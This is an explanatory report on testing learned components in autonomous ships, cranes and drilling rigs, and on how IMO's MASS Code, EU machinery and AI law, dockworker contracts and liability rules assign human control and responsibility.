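If an engineer has written a rule that a ship should turn when another vessel is 1.5 miles away, a tester can read the rule and try distances just above and below 1.5 miles. A learned component gets its behaviour from examples, and its numerical settings cannot be read as a list of rules. IMO's software principles are the same for both kinds, and include a well-defined design domain and an explanation for all decision-making processes. Such an explanation is hard to provide for a large neural network.

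A detector that finds objects in camera images can have an excellent average score and still be dangerous. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, of which 20 are kayaks. If the detector misses half the kayaks and nothing else, it scores 99.9%. Having many images of the same kayak helps less than it seems to, because glare or an unusual paddling position may hide the kayak in all of them. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of finding the kayak in each image, it would miss it in all of a set of ten images only about once in 1,000 sets. Testers therefore need a separate score for each kind of target, and enough examples of the rare ones.

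Testers also need to know what correct behaviour is, but the collision regulations do not define the angle within which an approaching ship counts as meeting head-on. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* notes that earlier studies used either 5° or 15° on each side. If a ship approaches from 10° to port, software that uses the 15° limit turns to starboard, while software that uses the 5° limit treats the other ship as crossing and at first holds its course. Software that uses one limit would therefore fail a test written for the other.

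Updates are a further problem because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the reason for the update. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 tests, and the new one fixes 15 of these failures but introduces ten others. The new version looks better because it fails only 15 tests, but it now fails in ten situations where the crew had learned to trust the system. IMO requires an additional survey after major changes, which may include updates that affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. A component that kept learning at sea would fit badly with this requirement because it would no longer be the version the surveyor examined.

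Language models are easier to accept as advisers because a person still decides. But they can give a confident wrong answer, and their answer may change when someone rephrases the question. If a language model drafts a voyage plan, a separate conventional program can check every leg against the chart. For a ship that draws 9 metres and needs a 2-metre margin, the program would reject any leg over water less than 11 metres deep. IMO also requires the master to verify and approve a plan before an autonomous navigation system uses it. The depth check is useful because a tired master may approve a well-written plan too easily.

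### Two tests from 2026

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) reports simulations of a collision-avoidance controller in four encounters adapted from a standard set. The ship stayed more than 550 metres from other vessels. In the simplest encounter, with a single ship approaching head-on, it stayed 597 metres away. The controller recalculated its commands ten times a second for 1,000 seconds, but these 10,000 calculations are successive steps in one encounter and count as a single test.

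The 550-metre separation, about 0.3 nautical miles, is slightly less than the uncomfortable margin in the earlier crossing example, although a small vessel in confined water may need less room. Even if the four encounters were a random sample of real traffic, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. The test shows that the method can work, but is much too small to show how reliable the method is.

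Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, took the opposite approach and trained software to cause collisions. The software controlled two ships near the one under test and could give each up to five new waypoints. Training rewarded it for steering towards an interception and penalised it for missing by a wide margin or changing direction abruptly, so that the ships would behave fairly realistically.

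After ten million training steps on 100 traffic situations, the most successful version caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of them, and the other two did so in 58 and 54. Only the most successful version could remember earlier observations, which helps when a tester cannot see inside the system. The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simplified and had a known flaw, so these figures are not failure rates for real ships. Some collisions may also have been unavoidable because two ships were steering to cause them.

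The method could be useful for testing updates, because testers can swap in a new version of the collision-avoidance system without rebuilding the simulation. They would still need to retrain the attacking software, since it may have learned only the old version's weaknesses.

### How much can simulation prove?

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish testing from verification. If X is the set of all situations in which a system must be safe, and T is the part of X that somebody has tried, then

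testing: the system is safe for every x in T

verification: the system is safe for every x in X

Verification in this strict sense means proof, but IMO uses the word for testing and evaluation against technical requirements. A function that is "designed and verified" to act alone may therefore have passed only a set of tests.

T is nearly always a tiny part of X. With only three values for each of B ZERO's 15 factors, there are over 14 million combinations, and simulating one encounter a second would take 166 days. Searching for failures, as Sitorus and colleagues did, is a better use of the time, but a search that finds none proves little. Their strongest attacker caused collisions in at least 14 situations where their weakest had found none, so a better attacker might also cause collisions in the 32 that remained.

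IMO allows simulation as part of testing and recommends it before a full-scale trial, but says that it "should not replace full-scale testing". The argument for relying more on simulation is that trials at sea take too long. Showing that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 600 days at sea at five encounters a day. A system that only just met this standard would still fail once every 200 days on average.

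A simulator can run 3,000 encounters quickly, but the results apply only to the simulated world. If the simulated radar never loses a small boat among the waves, more runs will not show how the software behaves when a real radar does. This limit is a good reason to keep IMO's rule. Trials at sea are probably most useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can replay each real encounter in it and see whether the simulated sensors and ship behave as the real ones did.

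### A fixed limit around a learned component

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by putting a simple limit around the learned component and verifying only the limit. Suppose a learned controller chooses the speed of a crane's trolley. A separate program passes on the requested speed u only up to a maximum:

v = min(u, v_max)

The maximum depends on d, the distance to the nearest stack. For the crane in the earlier example, which reacts in half a second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and needs three metres for the swing of the load, v_max satisfies

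0.5v_max + v_max² = d − 3

The trolley's maximum speed is 2 metres per second at eight metres from the stack, about 1.2 at five metres, and zero at three metres. These limits ensure that the trolley can always stop in time, whatever speed the learned controller requests. An engineer can prove this without knowing how the controller works, and the proof still holds if the controller is retrained.

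The proof depends on an accurate distance measurement, working brakes and enough allowance for swing. If the distance comes from a learned detector that has missed a container, the limit will not stop the crane from hitting it. The limit therefore needs its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, and the brakes need regular testing.

A ship in traffic often has no limit this simple. A rule to stay a mile from every other vessel is easy to check, but in a busy strait there may be no course that satisfies it, and stopping may not be safe either. Designers still have to test how well the software chooses between imperfect options, or keep it out of such waters, as B ZERO does.

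## What do laws, codes and labour contracts say about who is in charge?

The MASS Code requires a human master even for a ship that has passed every test and sails with nobody on board, and IMO expects that master to have the means to intervene when necessary. The rules for cranes and drilling rigs put other people in charge, with different powers.

The code uses modes of operation. For example, a company might list an ocean mode, in which software avoids other ships while an operator ashore supervises, and a harbour mode, in which the operator steers. The code's definitions do not include the four degrees of autonomy from IMO's 2018 review, although some press reports describe the code as covering them.

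### Which ships does the code cover?

The code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which in practice means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. It applies only if the flag state also finds that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for the ship. IMO adds that a ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces work the crew would do to count as a MASS, and that more automation is not enough by itself.

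Most of the ships described earlier therefore fall outside the code. The Yara Birkeland, the Genbu and the Zhi Fei each carry cargo between ports in a single country, the Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers, and Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable, and a country can also adopt it for its domestic ships.

The code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". A government that lets such ships operate in its waters may still require extra safety measures, so a flag-state certificate does not guarantee entry to a foreign port.

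Press reports also give conflicting dates for the mandatory code. According to IMO's own timetable, its Maritime Safety Committee will set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a phase in which countries gain experience with the voluntary code. IMO intends to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, after shipowners have had five and a half years under voluntary rules.

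### A master who may be ashore

IMO could not abolish the master, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications. The code allows the master to work from a remote operations centre unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be on board too.

This would affect plans to reduce crews in stages. If the code applied to the ASKO ships, for example, the captain could move ashore only when nobody else remained on board.

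The exception is also awkward for ships that normally have nobody on board. If two technicians board an uncrewed ship to repair a radar, the code, read literally, requires the master to come with them or hand over command to someone on board. Survivors picked up from a sinking yacht are also persons on board, and there may be no way to get a master to them. The rule makes sense because it ensures that someone can lead an evacuation, but flag states will have to decide how literally to apply it.

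A ship can have only one master at a time, but the code's chapter on crewing does not settle whether one person may be master of several ships at once. A master with two ships in trouble could not give each the dedicated attention IMO expects in an emergency. Handing one ship to a colleague would help only if the colleague already knew it well enough to take command quickly.

The master may work for a different company from the one that manages the ship. IMO allows a separate company to run remote operations centres under its own safety management system, which supplements the ship's. The master keeps "overriding authority", the traditional right to put safety ahead of the company's orders. That right may be harder to use in an office than on a ship in mid-ocean, because a manager in an office can replace the master within minutes.

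### Approving the plan and overriding the machine

The master has to approve the voyage plan and any change to it, but IMO lets the system deviate from the planned route within set limits. Without this allowance, autonomous collision avoidance would be ruled out, because every turn to avoid a ship departs from the planned route. The system must alert the master if circumstances call for a departure from the plan.

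In the crossing example, the ship turned 30° to starboard and held that course for 17 minutes at 12 knots. This takes it off its route by

12 × (17/60) × sin 30° = 1.7 miles

Whoever sets the distance limit decides how much the software may do alone. If the limit is one mile, the ship reaches it ten minutes after starting to turn, so a system that alerts the master at the start of the turn gives the master ten minutes to respond. A limit of half a mile gives the master only five.

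The code does not make clear whether the ship may cross the limit after an alert or has to wait for approval. Waiting would be dangerous if another ship were close. The better reading is probably that a temporary departure needs only an alert and a new route needs approval.

The master's duties are hardest to fulfil when decisions must be made fast. IMO wants people to have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, and the override to work immediately. Suppose a ship is travelling at 12 knots when its software detects an unlit boat 300 metres ahead. The ship will reach the boat in about 50 seconds and has to start turning almost at once. A master ashore can't study the situation and approve the turn in that time.

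On a strict reading, the software is not allowed to make this turn, because nobody had ample time to intervene. The ship would then be less safe than one with an alert officer on the bridge, who would turn without asking the master. On a loose reading, it is enough that the master chose to switch the system on and can switch it off. But a company could then appoint a master who has no influence over any decision that matters. IMO expects people to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate", which leaves some room for the loose reading, and flag states will have to work out how much.

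The override has to work from any place where someone can control the ship's navigation, but nobody ashore can use it while the link to the ship is down.

### What a crane's supervisor may do

In the European Union, the person who watches an autonomous machine will soon have much narrower powers than a ship's master. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers cranes in ports and on building sites, but not seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units or the machinery installed on them, so the same model of crane can be covered on a quay but not when installed on a ship.

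The regulation has special rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. This should include a driverless vehicle that carries containers, and probably a yard crane that travels between jobs. Where such a machine has a remote supervisor, that person may give it only three kinds of order:

- stop
- start
- move to a safe position and a safe state

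The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The control system must keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

A ship's master takes over to do what the software can't, while a crane's supervisor mainly decides whether the machine runs. This difference is reasonable because a crane in a fenced yard can usually stop safely, but a ship often can't.

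Yard operators supervise machines, but they also guide containers onto trucks from a remote desk. When guiding a container, they are "drivers" under the regulation, which includes people who guide a machine by remote control. The same operator may switch between the legal roles of supervisor and driver several times an hour. While a driver is in control, the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a fault appears in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

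In the European Union, the operator of a lifting machine must normally hold a control for as long as the load moves, so that letting go stops it. Automatic movement to a preselected position is allowed only where there is no risk of the load or the machine colliding. A terminal that wants automatic stacking must therefore first remove that risk, for example with fences and sensors.

The regulation also covers control systems whose behaviour can evolve after delivery. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. An independent body must assess any such system that uses machine learning for a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", however. A neural network that its maker trained and then froze does not evolve in the ordinary sense, so it is debatable whether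 it needs the independent assessment.

Designers must reduce stress on operators by, among other things, "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", a requirement that echoes Bainbridge. Having someone watch six screens all night in case a crane fails would seem to conflict with it.

Terminals can keep using their existing cranes. But if an owner adds automation that the manufacturer did not foresee, and this creates a new hazard that requires new protective devices, the law treats the owner as a manufacturer, with the same duties. This matters especially for terminals that buy automation piece by piece, because each supplier may assume that someone else has assessed the whole crane.

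### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties for products on the market on "high-risk" systems. A camera system that stops a crane when it detects a person could originally have been subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the overlap. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery.

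The duties are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. If the Commission takes until the deadline, new cranes will spend about 18 months under the regulation without these additional requirements, though its general safety requirements and its rules on self-evolving systems will apply throughout. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

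The AI Act also leaves marine equipment mostly to the marine sector's own rules. Drilling software on a mobile rig appears to be covered by neither the Machinery Regulation, which excludes the rig, nor the AI Act's high-risk rules, since the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention drilling.

That list does include some uses of AI to manage workers. The rules for these take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A terminal's software could be high-risk if it assigns tasks to crane operators based on their past behaviour. For a time, the AI Act may therefore impose more direct duties on software that assigns work to operators than on software that moves containers above people.

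### What dockworkers have negotiated

On the US East and Gulf coasts, a labour contract limits automation more directly than any safety law. The International Longshoremen's Association (the dockworkers' union) and the employers' group USMX concluded the contract in early 2025, and it runs until September 2030. It keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment on terms that protect jobs, reportedly including at least one new job for each additional crane.

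A crane could therefore meet every safety rule and still breach the contract, because a European regulator is concerned with whether an autonomous crane can hurt anyone, and the union with whether a member still works with it. The contract does not specify how much "human interaction" is enough. A person who lands every container by joystick clearly provides it, but it is more doubtful whether someone who only clears faults on six cranes provides it for each of them.

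The contract protects the operator's job but not the operator's authority. If a crane does the whole lift by itself and an operator presses a button at the end, the job still exists, but the operator may have no more control than an approver who presses a button by reflex. To protect the operator's judgement as well, a union would have to negotiate response times, the number of machines per person and the right to refuse a lift.

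The contract for dockworkers on the US West Coast, by contrast, has allowed employers to automate since 2008. The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles operates under it.

Seafarers may also lose legal protections when their work moves ashore. The Maritime Labour Convention, which covers matters such as hours of rest and the right to a paid journey home, defines a seafarer as someone who works on board a ship, so it is unclear whether an officer who steers a ship from an office qualifies. The IMO's MASS Code fills part of this gap. Under the Code, remote operators need at least the qualifications that the existing convention on seafarers' training requires, and companies have to allow for fatigue and rest when they decide how many operators a ship needs. A flag state may also count remote work as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. Otherwise, pay and working hours ashore depend on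 the law of the country where the remote control centre is.

### Human control on offshore rigs

Neither Norway nor the United States has a drilling equivalent of the MASS Code. Their offshore regulators regulate automated systems under existing rules on well control, emergency shutdown and management.

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to companies, but is specific about emergency shutdown. The shutdown system must work independently of other systems. People in the central control room must also be able to bring the installation to a safe condition without relying on the system's programmable parts. This goes further than IMO's independent override for ships, which could run on a second computer.

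The oil company that operates a Norwegian field must ensure that its contractors follow the rules, and it keeps that duty when it buys an automated drilling service. The workers' elected safety representative may also halt work that puts people in immediate danger.

US offshore rules require both a person who keeps watch and equipment that acts on its own. While a well is open, the oil company's representative, the toolpusher (who supervises the drillers) or a member of the rig crew must watch the rig floor continuously. The watch may stop once the crew has secured the well, for instance with the blowout preventer. To use cameras instead of a person, a company would need approval from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the US offshore regulator, and would have to show that they were at least as safe.

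The same rules require seabed blowout preventers to close the well automatically, without anyone's approval, if they lose power and hydraulic pressure from the rig or if the riser comes loose unexpectedly. The regulator has in effect given the machine authority where a person may no longer be able to act. The rules also require the critical controls on the rig's panels to be operated with two hands, so that nobody disconnects the ship by accidentally leaning on a button.

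Since Deepwater Horizon, the regulator has also required companies to make clear which person has ultimate authority over the work at any time, including when several installations work together. Everyone on board may stop work they believe is dangerous. These rules would not prevent two companies' software from giving conflicting commands, but one known person would have the authority to resolve the conflict.

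### Who is liable when software acts?

These rules cover who must be in charge much more fully than who pays after an accident. IMO wants ships' software to be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it. This helps an investigator find the right company but does not make that company liable.

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship hits a fishing vessel because the ship's software failed to recognise the vessel. The fishing vessel's owner would normally claim from the cargo ship's owner, who answers for the negligence of the master and crew. Under a 1910 convention that many maritime countries apply, ships share the loss in proportion to their fault. If the damage is $2 million and the cargo ship is 75% at fault, its owner pays $1.5 million.

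However, if a collision is accidental or its cause is uncertain, each side bears its own loss. The cargo ship's owner could argue that the master supervised properly, that the software had passed its tests and that nobody was negligent. A court might accept this, or it might treat a breach of the collision regulations as the ship's fault whether a person or the software made the decision. The second approach seems fairer to the fishing crew, who had no say in the choice of software, but courts have not yet settled the question.

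The remote operations company could be liable for its own negligence, such as giving one operator too many ships. The shipowner might also recover money from it under their contract. Shipowners, managers and operators can usually cap their total liability at an amount based on the ship's size. The remote operations company has a good argument that it counts as an operator, but a software manufacturer probably can't use the cap. After a large accident, claimants would have a reason to sue the manufacturer even if the owner was more clearly at fault.

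New EU rules on defective products should make some of those claims easier. They apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules do not cover damage to property used only for work, so an injured fisherman could claim against the manufacturer, but his employer could not recover the cost of the boat under them.

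In the United States, a crane's manufacturer may also be liable for an accident. Dockworkers there can usually claim compensation from their employer without proving fault, and in return they can't sue the employer for negligence. They can still sue the manufacturer. If software takes over decisions that operators used to make, manufacturers will probably face more of these lawsuits.

Drilling companies mostly settle liability in advance by contract. In many offshore contracts, each company bears the cost of injuries to its own employees and damage to its own equipment, regardless of fault. If a service company's software wrecks the contractor's top drive, the contractor may have to pay for the damage. This avoids arguments about which program caused the failure, but it weakens the service company's financial reason to prevent one.

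Such contracts don't bind outsiders, and courts can still divide the blame. In 2014 a US judge assigned 67% of the fault for the Macondo blowout to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. A court could divide fault in the same way between companies whose software jointly controlled a well, if it could find out what each program had done.

| Party | Likely basis for a claim | What remains unsettled |
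|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | Negligence of the master, the crew or the company | Whether a software error counts as the ship's fault |
| Remote operations company | Its own negligence, or its contract with the owner | Whether it can cap its liability |
| Manufacturer | A defective product, or its contract with the buyer | Whether a learned system that passed its tests is defective |
| Terminal operator | Its duties as an employer | Whether adding automation also made it the crane's manufacturer |
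| Oil company | Pollution law, often without proof of fault | How much it can recover from suppliers of software |

All these claims depend on records. IMO asks ships to keep enough data to reconstruct what the software and the remote operators did, but only for a set period of at least 30 days. The European Union requires machines with self-evolving software to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. An injured worker may need a court order to see that data, and the machine may have deleted it by the time a lawyer asks for it.
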